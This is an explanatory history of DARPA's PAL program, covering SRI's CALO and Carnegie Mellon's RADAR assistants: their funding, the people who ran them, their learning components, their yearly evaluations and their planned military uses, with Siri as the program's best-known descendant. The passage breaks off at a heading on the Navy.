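# DARPA's PAL Program, SRI's CALO Assistant and the Origins of Siri

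## How DARPA set up the program, and who ran it

The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. Starting in 2003, DARPA paid two teams to build software assistants that would learn from the people using them. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California, led the larger team and built CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began the smaller project, RADAR (Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning). Most people who know of PAL know it through Siri, the company that SRI spun out in 2007 and Apple bought in 2010.

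DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO) ran the program. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, had imagined people and computers working together in symbiosis, and the research he and his successors funded helped produce the personal computer and the Internet. The original office lasted from 1962 to 1985. As Brachman and Lemnios (2002) explain in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, DARPA revived it to pursue Licklider's idea again. Ronald Brachman became director in 2002, with Zachary Lemnios as deputy.

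### Why DARPA returned to complete systems

DARPA had tried to build complete intelligent systems before. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), who all managed AI research at the agency, describe these attempts in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. Between 1966 and 1972, SRI used DARPA money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot that could perceive its surroundings and plan its own actions. DARPA tried again in the 1980s with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for a self-driving vehicle and for the Pilot's Associate, a kind of electronic crew member for fighter aircraft. The vehicle crossed open country at up to 5 kilometers an hour and finished about three-quarters of its test runs. DARPA canceled the vehicle's funding in 1988.

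The Pilot's Associate's failure was more instructive. Lockheed's team built five expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, and carefully engineered the links between them. When the team ran all five together, their strategies conflicted, and so did the advice they gave the pilot. The engineers then added a "plan and goal graph", a shared record of what the pilot was trying to do, so that every component worked from the same goals. The software still had no general way to reason about geometry, for example to recognize a maneuver and project where it would lead. The assistant never reached working pilots.

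DARPA then pulled back and supported the fields of AI separately. The Army did end up using DARPA's main assistant project of the 1990s, the Command Post of the Future, but as a tool for staff to share maps and information. Its developers had dropped the speech interface and the heavier knowledge-based components.

### What DARPA meant by a cognitive system

On June 14, 2002, DARPA announced the Cognitive Information Processing Technology Initiative and invited proposals (DARPA, 2002). DARPA used "cognitive system" to mean software that can reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain itself and cope with surprise. Brachman described such systems as ones that "know what they're doing". DARPA also mentioned self-awareness and imagination in the announcement.

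David Gunning, who managed PAL, wanted software that learned from experience the way a person does. In *Beyond Science Fiction*, a speech at a DARPA conference in March 2004, he compared a satellite navigation unit with a visitor who drives to DARPA's offices (Gunning, 2004). The visitor fumbles through the first trip, then learns the rush-hour traffic and the short cuts. The unit gives a better route the first time but repeats it on every later trip, and it is useless if the visitor takes the train.

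Brachman, Gunning and Burke use the example of assembling a desk from parts to explain why all these abilities should be built together. A person needs knowledge of boards, screws and drawers to see the pieces as separate objects, to understand the instructions, and to notice that a drawer is upside down. On this view, perception, reasoning and learning depend on one another too closely for separate teams to perfect each one and join them at the end. IPTO's own sketch of a cognitive system therefore made learning a function of every part rather than giving it a separate box. The sketch had three layers of processing: automatic reactions, deliberate reasoning, and reflection, in which the system examines its own reasoning and changes course.

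The same authors concede that most successful AI systems have had one central algorithm with other components supporting it, but object that such systems break down, often abruptly, outside the narrow task they were designed for. The Pilot's Associate supports half of their case, since it showed that well-made parts can fail when combined. It was still an open question in 2002 whether tighter integration would produce a more flexible system, and PAL was DARPA's way of testing this.

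Brachman and Lemnios gave three reasons for thinking the time was right. Computer hardware was approaching the capacity of animal brains, neuroscience had advanced during the 1990s, and AI was already used in deep-space missions, speech recognition and data mining. They admitted that no single reason was conclusive. Gunning emphasized the third, arguing that twenty years of what he called "science projects" had produced programs that spotted credit card fraud better than people did, but that nobody had yet combined the pieces.

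### The military purpose

DARPA considered existing software brittle because programmers had to foresee every contingency, and someone had to reprogram the system when circumstances changed. On its program page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, DARPA argued that software able to adapt by itself could drastically cut the Department of Defense's spending on information systems.

The other problem was that command centers needed hundreds of staff to support a small number of decision-makers. DARPA hoped that software assistants would make these centers smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), which explains its research spending, DARPA added that the armed forces were cutting manpower while the workload of those who remained kept growing. It promised "dramatic manpower reductions."

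In his 2004 speech, Gunning gave an example of what he expected such an assistant to do. A commander asks for an alert if the enemy becomes active on the left flank. The software needs knowledge of what a flank is and what this commander prefers, and it must reason about where the flank currently lies and which areas to watch. If the request is unclear, it may ask, as a last resort, whether "activity" means any vehicle or only a coordinated maneuver. It should also perceive when the commander is talking and wait, and it should handle the next request better than this one.

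At the same conference, Brachman chose a more familiar model, the company clerk Radar from the television comedy MASH, who "knew what his colonel needed before the colonel did" (Nextgov, 2004).

When DARPA awarded the contracts, *DARPA's Digital Flunkies* (2003) reported that some defense analysts found it hard to see the military value of software that schedules meetings and answers routine email. Their doubts had a basis, because DARPA justified PAL by the needs of commanders but commissioned an office assistant. The plan depended on skills learned in an office carrying over to a command post.

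### Learning in the wild

DARPA also required the assistants to learn "in the wild", meaning through ordinary use and without programmers adding the knowledge. Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2006), who tested RADAR at Carnegie Mellon, explain in *The RADAR Test Methodology* that the learning had to happen through the screens and exchanges that a regular user sees.

Steinfeld and colleagues give an example from RADAR's test problem, which was to rearrange a conference after a crisis, so the capacity of rooms mattered. They call it brute force if someone copies the specifications of the campus buildings into the program all at once. It counts as learning in the wild if RADAR works out that the capacity of one particular room is important and asks the user, who looks it up and types it in. The stored fact is the same in both cases, but in the second the program identified what it was missing.

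The rule made the research harder. Robinson, who interviewed Gunning for *Virtual Assistant Era Looms*, reports that researchers had to rethink most machine learning methods. They often had to make the methods interactive and able to learn continuously, and always had to embed them in the system's reasoning. The rule also gave the yearly tests a clear comparison, because knowledge engineers had typed in could not be mistaken for learning.

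### The solicitation and the contracts

IPTO turned its general call into a specific one on November 20, 2002. In a notice to contractors, *Cognitive Information Processing Technology* (2002), DARPA asked for an "Enduring, Personalized, Cognitive Assistant" and gave teams 29 days to reply. "Enduring" meant the assistant would learn over months or years and keep its knowledge through crashes and shutdowns. "Personalized" meant it would learn from watching its user or from direct instruction. DARPA wanted it to work in an office and modeled it on an executive's personal assistant.

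In the notice, DARPA suggested that after a year a team might demonstrate simple meeting scheduling and the extraction of names and events from email. After three years, the assistant might hold a conversation in natural language and prepare the papers for a meeting before anyone asked. DARPA also wanted technology general enough for other uses, and warned against an ad hoc system that would serve only as a demonstration.

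DARPA (2003) announced the awards on July 16, 2003. SRI received $22 million and Carnegie Mellon $7 million, each for the first phase of a five-year contract. SRI had 20 subcontractors. Most were universities or university institutes, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Yale. The companies were Boeing's Phantom Works, Dejima and Fetch Technologies. Carnegie Mellon was also one of SRI's subcontractors, so it contributed to both assistants. It drew the researchers for its own assistant, RADAR, from its own campus.

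The 2002 notice had required every bidder to combine a lead integrator with specialized research centers. Both teams ended up with three tiers:

- Research groups worked on individual problems such as machine learning, perception, planning and dialogue.
- An integration group selected the best of their results, modified them and combined them into a working assistant.
- An application group worked with DARPA on versions for military commanders.

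According to Robinson, about half of the money went to some 20 universities and research centers. By the time of that interview, SRI was the prime contractor for both RADAR and CALO, so Carnegie Mellon had handed over the lead on RADAR by 2008 at the latest, the year Gunning left DARPA.

The names PAL and CALO also changed in meaning. In July 2003 PAL stood for "Perceptive Assistant that Learns". DARPA still used "Perceptive" that November in another *Cognitive Information Processing Technology* notice (2003), which sought an independent evaluator, but by March 2004 Gunning was saying "Personalized". CALO stood for "Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes" in July 2003, and its later name replaced "Observes" with "Organizes". SRI took the acronym from the Latin *calonis*, which DARPA translated as "soldier's assistant".

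### Cost, size and end date

Accounts of PAL differ on how much it cost, how many people worked on it and when it finished. On its history page, *Artificial intelligence*, SRI describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million program with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. DARPA's budget sheets suggest a larger total. The table gives the amounts from the 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2010 sheets; some are estimates DARPA made before the year was over.

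| US fiscal year | Budget line | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Integrated Cognitive Systems: PAL and a second program | 31.0 |
| 2005 | Integrated Cognitive Systems: PAL and a second program | 45.4 |
| 2006 | Integrated Cognitive Systems: only PAL listed | 49.5 |
| 2007 | PAL | 39.2 |
| 2008 | PAL | 34.1 |
| 2009 | PAL | 27.3 |
| 2010 | PAL | 26.3 |
| 2011 | PAL (request) | 16.3 |

The first five years add up to $199 million. That is the most PAL could have received from this budget, because the line for 2004 and 2005 also covered a program on military command and intelligence systems. The three years from 2006 to 2008 come to $123 million. If PAL cost $150 million over five years, only $27 million of the $76 million budgeted for 2004 and 2005 can have gone to it. That is possible, but SRI's $150 million looks low as a total for DARPA's spending, though it may be about right for the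 research contracts alone. Over the whole period to 2011, the table implies a total between $193 million and $269 million.

PAL's core research effort ran from 2003 to 2008, but its funding continued until 2011. The original contracts ran for five years from 2003, and DARPA planned the last of its yearly evaluations for 2008. The later funding went partly to new work, under the same program name, on agents that would find and process information on the web. In its *RDT&E Project Justification* (2011), DARPA attributed part of a planned cut for fiscal 2012 to the completion of PAL.

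Estimates of the team's size also differ in what they include. In a sidebar to the history by Brachman, Gunning and Burke, Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, puts CALO alone at more than 400 researchers from more than 25 universities. A DARPA chart in the same article gives more than 100 university researchers and students at more than 20 institutions. Some of the difference arises because membership changed over the years. The chart includes Harvard, Oregon State and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, none of which was among the 20 subcontractors of 2003, and it omits Boeing and Yale. There were 20-odd institutions at any one time, and more than 25 over the life of the project. The number of researchers is less certain, because SRI gives 300 and Cheyer recalls more than 400, but neither provides a list.

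### The people in charge

Brachman directed IPTO from 2002 to 2005. He was known for his work in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store knowledge in a form that a program can use to draw conclusions. He launched the cognitive systems initiative and was the contact for the solicitation that produced PAL, but he left well before PAL ended.

Gunning managed PAL itself. He had degrees in psychology and computer science and had worked at DARPA from 1994 to 2000, where he managed the Command Post of the Future. He returned in 2003, was presenting PAL as his own effort by March 2004, and stayed until 2008. Robert Kohout succeeded him, and DARPA's website listed Kohout as program manager in August 2009, after PAL's original five-year term had ended.

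Bill Mark, who had headed SRI's Information and Computing Sciences Division since 1998, was SRI's principal investigator, responsible to DARPA for the research. Ray Perrault was co-principal investigator and James Arnold was program director. Cheyer, the chief architect, had to make software from all these institutions run as one assistant, which he used every day in his own work.

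## How CALO was built and how it learned

DARPA wanted an assistant for command posts but asked for an office assistant. Bill Mark explains in Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* that office work was the one setting that researchers from so many universities all knew. They could also use the assistant in their own jobs, as DARPA wanted. One drawback was that many of CALO's early users were computer researchers, who probably tolerated more faults than a commander's staff would.

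If, for example, a colleague cancelled an hour before a meeting, CALO had to decide whether to reschedule. If the meeting went ahead, CALO had to gather the documents its user would need, transcribe the discussion and list the tasks that people agreed to do. DARPA's diagram of CALO in *DARPA's Impact on AI* divides this work among four "managers", for knowledge, information, tasks and meetings. A further layer reconciled the results of the separate learning programs.

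### IRIS and the knowledge base

Ordinary office programs keep separate records. A calendar stores a meeting and a mail program stores messages, but nothing connects either of them to the project they concern. CALO's desktop environment, IRIS (short for "Integrate. Relate. Infer. Share."), made these connections. Cheyer, Park and Giuli (2005), in *IRIS*, give the example of recording that Tom Jones, the manager of Project X, presented a particular file at a particular meeting. That record combines information from a file manager, a calendar, a contact list and project management software.

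The team expected people to give up their usual email program or browser only for something equally complete. It therefore embedded existing software in IRIS, including Mozilla's email program and browser and a calendar from OpenOffice. Embedding also let IRIS receive a signal whenever the user opened a message or web page, so the learning programs could offer suggestions while the user was still looking at it.

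The knowledge base behind these applications stored each person, meeting, file and project once, together with the links between them. Its categories came from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things found in an office and how they can be related. CALO already had one, with some rules for common-sense reasoning, written for a program called the Knowledge Machine. That program was not suited to the hundreds of thousands of records that one person's desktop produces, so the team translated the definitions, but not the rules, into a standard web language, which IRIS used to store its data. CALO then had two representations of the user's work, which the team had to keep compatible.

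The ontology could change while CALO was in use. Cheyer called this "concept learning" in the abstract of his 2006 Ontolog Forum talk, *Ontolog invited Speaker Presentation*, which described learning algorithms that extended and modified the ontology's categories as well as filling them with facts.

### Inferring who works on what

To judge whether the meeting can go ahead without Ana, CALO needs to know how she is involved in Project X. Users could enter this information themselves, but few would keep it up to date, and DARPA's rule about learning in the wild prevented programmers from supplying it. Cheyer and his co-authors describe how IRIS built it up from the user's own material:

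1. IRIS read incoming email and added each message and correspondent to the knowledge base. It could match "Rich Giuli" with "Richard Giuli".
2. A program from the University of Massachusetts searched the web pages of each new contact for contact details and for keywords that described the person's expertise.
3. A program from the University of Washington opened the user's documents, spreadsheets and presentations and extracted information about people, such as references to their publications.
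4. Clustering algorithms grouped similar emails and proposed each group as a project. The most prominent phrase became the project's name, and the senders and recipients became its participants.
5. A Bayesian classifier, which estimates probabilities from evidence such as words and links, suggested the project to which each email, file, web page or appointment belonged. The user could correct it.
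6. Other programs drew on the results. One predicted whether the user would reply to a message, and another assembled a "PrepPack" of attachments, files and web pages for a meeting.

If Ana and the user often email each other about Project X, CALO's clustering identifies her as a participant in the project. CALO then uses the same links to find papers for the meeting's PrepPack.

Mistakes could spread through this sequence. If the clustering merged two projects, the classifier would learn from the merged group and the PrepPack would include irrelevant papers. Some suggestions also combined several predictors, so it was not obvious which one had caused an error. When the user rejected a PrepPack suggestion, each predictor adjusted, and so did the "meta-learner", a program that learned how to combine them.

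### Predicting the current task

CALO also needed to know what its user was doing at any moment. Office workers change tasks often. *Activity Recognition in TaskTracer and CALO* (Dietterich, Keiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a median of 18 minutes between interruptions and more than 11 minutes to return to the interrupted work.

Oregon State University, a member of the CALO team, had developed a system called TaskTracer that recorded which files, messages and web pages a person used for each task. This would help with the meeting about Project X, because a budget file that never mentions the project would still count as part of it if the user opened the file while working on the project. At first, users had to tell TaskTracer whenever they changed tasks, and they often forgot. To address this problem, Shen, Li, Dietterich and Herlocker introduced TaskPredictor in *A hybrid learning system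 for recognizing user tasks from desktop activities* (2006).

TaskPredictor examined the words in the active window's title and in its file path or web address. For email, it used the sender, the set of recipients and the words in the subject line. It kept only the features most informative about the task and passed them to two classifiers. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as independent evidence. The other was a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between examples of different tasks.

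The support vector machine chose the task, but the naive Bayes classifier determined whether TaskPredictor should make a prediction at all. Dietterich, Herlocker and Stumpf (2007), in *TaskTracer*, give the calculation:

P(X) = Σ P(task) × P(X | task)

Here X is the set of features, P(task) is the probability of a task before considering them, and P(X | task) is the probability of seeing those features during that task. The sum runs over all the user's tasks. A low total means the window or message is unlike anything in the training data. TaskPredictor made a prediction only when the total exceeded a threshold.

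Raising the threshold gave fewer but more reliable predictions, which was important because each one could interrupt the user. Predictions appeared in a balloon in the corner of the screen, where the user could switch to the predicted task, stay with the current one or pick another from a menu. Predicting correctly was hard because the two people whose desktop activity the team used for testing each had more than 80 tasks. A later version checked the user's open windows once a minute for signs of a switch between projects, such as several files closing at once.

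### Managing tasks and learning procedures

CALO's task manager handled decisions such as what to do about Ana's cancellation. Myers, Berry and colleagues designed it to relieve the user of routine work and to step in when overload led to oversights or mistakes, as they describe in *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (2007). They built it around a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, its goals and the plans it has adopted.

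In the example, the beliefs include Ana's role in the project and the other participants' calendars. The desire is to hold a meeting with everyone essential. The intention is either to keep the original time or to find another, in which case the scheduling agent, PTIME, searches for one. Myers and colleagues' system also monitored plans as they ran, so it could respond if someone else canceled.

The agent needed procedures to follow, and offices have too many for programmers to write them all. *Learning Email Procedures for the Desktop* describes LAPDOG, a system that let users teach CALO procedures by demonstration. Much office work consists of moving information from one program to another. For example, a user might save a report that arrived by email, copy its title into a form and send the form to an administrator. To reuse this procedure, LAPDOG had to learn that the title in the form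 comes from whichever report has just arrived. If it learned only the words the user typed during the demonstration, the procedure would not work for the next report. LAPDOG could automate all of a procedure or only some of its steps.

Users could also give instructions in writing. *Information integration for the masses* (Blythe, Kapoor and colleagues, 2008) describes three tools added to CALO for combining information from online sources. One created programs that fetched data from a source, another matched that data to a common ontology, and the third turned the user's text instructions into a plan. The researchers found that even relative novices could build plans for various office and travel problems.

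A third approach required no teaching. In the 2009 work on activity recognition, Dietterich and colleagues recorded four people preparing and reviewing conference papers, filing travel claims and browsing the web. Their software mapped how information moved between files, emails and web pages, then searched for recurring patterns. It found five workflows, including one in which a person saves an attachment, edits it under a new name and sends it back. When the team tested how well the software recognized workflows for a user it had not trained on, 91 percent of its predictions were correct, but it found only two-thirds of what it should have. It was especially poor at recognizing the first step of a workflow, when an offer of help would save the most work.

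### Understanding the meeting

A component called the CALO Meeting Assistant transcribed what people said in meetings. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the assistant's speech recognition used hidden Markov models, which inferred the sequence of words from the sounds the microphones picked up. Meetings were hard to transcribe because several people took part and used the specialized language of their work.

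To find action items in a meeting transcript, CALO had to combine what different people said. One person may say "I could send the budget by Friday" and another may answer "fine", so the task and deadline come from one speaker and the agreement from the other. The meeting manager therefore included software to identify the topic, follow a conversation among several people and detect agreement. *Ontology-based multi-party meeting understanding* (Purver, Niekrasz and Peters, 2005) describes an approach to this problem based on an ontology, a shared set of categories. This is useful because "the budget" should lead to a file that CALO has already stored. Cheyer recalls that CALO tracked the commitments people made in meetings to help the user keep project plans up to date.

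CALO analyzed email in a similar way, labeling messages in a thread by their purpose, such as requesting a meeting or proposing to deliver a piece of work.

### Combining probability and logic

Programs could reach different conclusions about the same fact. Ana's email might suggest she works on Project X while her documents suggest she works on something else. The Pilot's Associate had run into the same kind of conflict.

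Ordinary logic does not handle such conflicts well, because a single exception makes a general rule false. A separate probability for each fact is not enough either, since it leaves out general relations, such as the tendency of an email and its attachment to belong to the same project. CALO used Markov logic, which, as Domingos, Kok and colleagues explain in *Markov Logic*, attaches a numerical weight to each logical rule. Breaking a rule then makes a situation less probable without making it impossible. The probability of a situation is:

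P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

- x is a "possible world", which assigns true or false to every statement, including "Ana works on Project X".
- wᵢ is the weight of rule i. A larger weight means stronger evidence.
- nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which rule i holds in that world. A rule about attachments counts once for every attachment that obeys it.
- Σ adds up the weights multiplied by these counts, over all the rules.
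- exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of that sum.
- Z is the total of exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)) over all possible worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ana often writes about Project X, and the only rule that bears on her work is that people who often write about a project usually work on it. This rule has a weight of 1.5. If two worlds differ only in whether Ana works on Project X, the rule adds 1.5 to the sum for the world where she does and nothing for the other. Z is the same for both and cancels out, so the odds that she works on the project are exp(1.5), or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

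CALO then learns that Ana belongs to a different department, and a rule with a weight of 0.5 counts this as evidence against her working on Project X. The sums for the two worlds are now 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the odds fall to exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.73. CALO would still conclude that Ana probably works on the project.

*Integrating Multiple Learning Components Through Markov Logic* (Dietterich and Bao, 2008) lists some of the weights used in CALO. The rule that an email and its attachment belong to the same project had a weight of 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 90 percent in the absence of other evidence. The rule for accepting a user's statement about an email's project had a weight of 2.94, or 95 percent, so enough contrary evidence could outweigh the user's statement. CALO also converted classifiers' predictions into weights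 with the formula w = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.51 received a weight of only 0.04 and had very little influence.

The rules also let classifiers learn from each other. If the email classifier assigned a message to Project X, the attachment rule extended that label to the attached document, which became a training example for the document classifier. This could become circular, with a classifier training on its own weak predictions and then assigning them high confidence.

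Dietterich and Bao tried two designs for the Probabilistic Consistency Engine, the software that applied the rules. In the first, the engine searched for the most probable world and took training examples from it. To avoid circularity, it ignored a classifier's own predictions when preparing that classifier's examples. This required a separate calculation for each classifier, and the researchers eventually wanted 10 to 20 classifiers. In the second, the engine estimated the probability of each statement from its 200 most recent samples of possible worlds. The classifiers then trained on examples weighted by these probabilities, so less certain labels had less effect.

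The researchers compared the designs on files from 14 CALO users, who had each sorted about 100 files into four projects. The collection contained no email, so the researchers treated half the files as messages and paired some of them with documents from the same project, which served as attachments. The design that used the most probable world did about as well as classifiers working alone. The design that used probabilities did better, and its advantage grew with the number of pairs. The test conditions were favorable because every artificial attachment obeyed the attachment rule, which real attachments would sometimes break. The researchers also kept the weights of the rules fixed, although they acknowledged that people are better at writing rules than at choosing weights.

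### Explanations and trust

With so many programs involved, a user might not understand why CALO had moved a meeting. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE), which explained what CALO was doing and why. In Ana's case, a useful explanation would mention her cancellation, the goal of having every essential person present and the procedure CALO was following. The procedure needed explaining because CALO might have learned it from a user's demonstration. McGuinness and colleagues wanted users to be confident that CALO's knowledge of a task reflected standard practice and that CALO was applying it appropriately.

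Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, interviewed participants in tests of CALO about what affected their trust in it. They identified eight themes that significantly influenced trust and based guidelines for designers on them. They concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns. All three had also worked on the ICEE paper, so this conclusion supported their own approach. They based it on an analysis of the concerns users raised, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between people who received explanations and people who did not.

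### The costs of integration and CALO Express

Several IRIS developers and a few other CALO researchers used IRIS as their main office software. Another 15 people used it for a few weeks during a formal evaluation, and the team interviewed them afterward. Most of the comments were positive, and users particularly liked the contact information that IRIS found automatically. One user wondered why IRIS had marked a long email from his boss as a meeting request. When he reread it, he found that his boss wanted to meet that afternoon and expected him to bring a finished piece of work.

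Users complained most about IRIS's slowness. It took a long time to start, and selecting an email set off many research programs that each had to process the message. Cheyer and colleagues found that three learning components accounted for 68 percent of the startup time and 72 percent of the memory use. Users also disliked that the IRIS window sometimes jumped to the front of the screen while they were doing something else.

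Sharing information between users also caused problems. In the first version, each copy of IRIS read a common log of changes and applied them to its own knowledge base. Nothing prevented two people from changing the same record at once, so their copies became inconsistent, and the team temporarily removed the feature.

Most users would not adopt IRIS as their main work environment until the team dealt with such problems, and even a faster version would have required them to give up their familiar programs. To reach more people, Cheyer's team therefore made CALO Express, a lighter version for Microsoft Office users. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI*, CALO Express grew out of improvements Cheyer made as he used CALO himself. The same work led to Active Ontologies, the lightweight toolkit on which SRI later built Siri.

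## Testing the assistants and adapting them for military staffs

DARPA put both PAL assistants through a yearly "go/no-go" test to decide whether their projects would continue. CALO's test was a written exam, and RADAR's measured how well people did a difficult job with the assistant's help.

### CALO's yearly exam

Before each exam, CALO spent a week learning from its users. Evaluators then gave it an adapted version of the standardized tests used in schools (Lange, Carlin and colleagues, 2007, *PAL Boot Camp*). The test had 153 questions of the kind an administrative assistant should be able to answer, and most of them were about what CALO had learned of the user's life.

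CALO could have answered some of these questions with knowledge that programmers had built in, so the evaluators measured how much its performance improved over the week. Built-in knowledge could not account for the improvement because it was there from the start. The evaluators also compared the results with those of earlier years.

*DARPA's Impact on AI* describes these tests but gives no scores. SRI's researchers first discussed their attempt to quantify CALO's learning in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), eight years after the core research ended. Brachman, Gunning and Burke admit that building an assistant to pass the tests was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", but they think the pressure also led to new insights. They do not explain what was counterproductive, but the experience of the team behind PTIME, CALO's scheduling agent, suggests an answer.

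### Why PTIME's learning was hard to measure

PTIME (Personalized Time Management) let a user type a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". It treated the time, place and participants as soft constraints, which it could relax if no schedule satisfied them all. It then typically offered 10 schedules, including those it rated highest and others that added variety. Each option was a whole schedule because PTIME would move existing appointments if necessary. When the user chose one, PTIME compared it with the rejected options and updated its model of the user's preferences.

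PTIME needed many real scheduling choices to learn well. A person who schedules an imaginary meeting loses nothing by accepting a bad time, so the choice reveals little about their preferences. But people would trust PTIME with their real calendars only if it was already reliable and easy to use. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) listed usability and robustness among the challenges. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) described the difficulty of collecting enough data without a fully working, deployed system.

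DARPA had required learning in the wild, but the researchers mostly tested PTIME's learning in a laboratory setting that simulated a period of real use. Testing in the wild would have cost much more, because the team would have had to develop the software further first. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018), a retrospective by a team member, reports the team's view that CALO's evaluation paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable.

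The yearly tests probably made this worse, because a team that had to show improvement after a week of learning had good reason to work on the learning and put off fixing a slow interface like that of IRIS. Leaving the interface slow could also limit the learning, since an assistant can't learn from people who have stopped using it.

### The RADAR test of 2005–2006

Carnegie Mellon's researchers tested whether RADAR helped someone do a job. Steinfeld and colleagues recruited people unconnected with the project and asked each to stand in for the absent organizer of a four-day conference. The conference had more than 130 talks and posters and had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. Participants had to reschedule the events, correct the website, change orders for catering and equipment, and send a briefing to the conference chair.

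They worked from 107 emails, 42 of them irrelevant. Undergraduate English majors had written the emails and left natural mistakes in them. In one, a speaker said he had opera tickets for his wedding anniversary on Wednesday and wanted the whole day free. In another, the organizer's niece asked about cheap tickets for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Only the first email affected the schedule, so neither a person nor a program could sort the messages by topic alone.

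One group used ordinary tools, mainly Outlook, an Excel spreadsheet and web forms. A second group used RADAR with its learning switched off, and a third used it with learning on. Everyone had half an hour of instruction and then two hours to work, with a short break in the middle. Both versions of RADAR contained all the knowledge programmers had supplied, so the difference between them came from learning in the wild.

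Junior members of the project, most of them unfamiliar with machine learning, had trained RADAR beforehand, rather than the participants themselves. The test therefore showed whether knowledge learned from one person could help another, but not whether RADAR could adapt to its own user, which was the "personalized" part of PAL.

The evaluators scored each person's work from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds of the score, with penalties for spending money and for asking fictional characters to give up their rooms. The website and the briefing each counted for one-sixth. In the table, lower ratings are better.

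| | Ordinary tools | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 34 | 32 |
| Mean score (0 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.633 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The learning delta is the difference between the two RADAR scores:

0.633 − 0.534 = 0.099

The total gain over ordinary tools is:

0.633 − 0.507 = 0.126

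Steinfeld and colleagues calculated that learning accounted for about 78 percent of the total gain. Most of the benefit came from making the schedule and publishing it on the website. RADAR had learned from examples how to publish many changes to the website at once.

The learning delta is the most reliable of these results. Both RADAR groups took the test in spring 2006, and the reported p-value was below 0.0001, so a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance if learning had no effect. The comparison with ordinary tools is weaker because the group using them took the test in fall 2005. An outside company scored that group's work, while Carnegie Mellon's team used the company's software to score the RADAR groups. Any difference between the people recruited in the two periods would affect the total gain of 0.126, and therefore the 78 percent, but not the learning delta.

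RADAR without learning scored only 0.027 higher than ordinary tools. Steinfeld and colleagues call this difference significant, but their p-value is 0.088, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test therefore gives little evidence that RADAR helped when its learning was switched off.

Participants also found ordinary tools easier to use than either version of RADAR, which had known usability flaws. They rated ordinary tools more useful than RADAR without learning. With learning on, they rated RADAR nearly as useful as ordinary tools, and the difference was not significant.

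The group with learning did worse on only one part of the job, the briefing. Only 28 percent of that group wrote one, compared with 56 percent of the group without learning, although everyone could earn an extra $4 for it. For this version of RADAR, the engineers had removed the component that helped with briefings. Steinfeld and colleagues think the difference probably came from how people chose to divide their time. If so, an assistant that helps with some tasks may lead its user to neglect the others. That would be a serious fault in a command post, where staff brief their commander every day.

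Later versions of RADAR did better. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), in *RADAR*, added a comparison with people who had a human assistant, the standard the researchers had set for RADAR's fourth year. People using RADAR with learning had a clear advantage over this group, as well as over people using ordinary tools or RADAR without learning.

Faulring, Myers and colleagues report in *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload* that novices scored 37 percent better with RADAR's help and made about a quarter as many errors. In the 2006 test, RADAR with learning had scored 25 percent higher than ordinary tools and 19 percent higher than RADAR without learning. The later gain was larger than both, and some of the improvement may have come from a better interface. The new version put the tasks it found in emails into a to-do list and suggested an order for them, which it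 had learned by observing experts.

### Four military systems

DARPA planned to adapt the office assistants for command posts. In *Task assistant*, Peintner, Dinger and colleagues (2009) describe adapting a task manager from office to military use. An office worker manages a varied set of personal tasks, whereas military staff work in teams, follow standard procedures and keep to different time scales. A command post therefore needed more than a program that had learned one person's habits.

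DARPA chose four military systems for PAL. The table separates what it planned from what happened.

| System | Planned use of PAL | Tried | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Command Post of the Future | Prepare daily briefings | Demonstration in 2006, evaluations in 2008 and 2010 | Iraq and Afghanistan, from 2010 |
| Strategic Command, SKIWeb | Assist users of the command's information system | Prototype | None reported |
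| Air Force, air tasking orders | Supply data and handle communications | Early work with Air Combat Command | None reported |
| Navy, Composeable FORCEnet | Generate blogs that keep staff informed | Simulation of how to train an assistant | None reported |

The Air Force had the clearest need to reduce staff. An air tasking order sets out a day's air operations and takes 72 hours to prepare. Because the Air Force issues one every 24 hours, its staff are always working on three. Robinson reports that the work took 12 senior officers, working in shifts, and that DARPA wanted an assistant connected to the Air Force's battle management software to do some of it. He also describes the prototype for SKIWeb and a version for CompanyCommander.com, an online system for Army officers, but these were plans for the coming summer and he gives no results.

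### The Navy's approval problem

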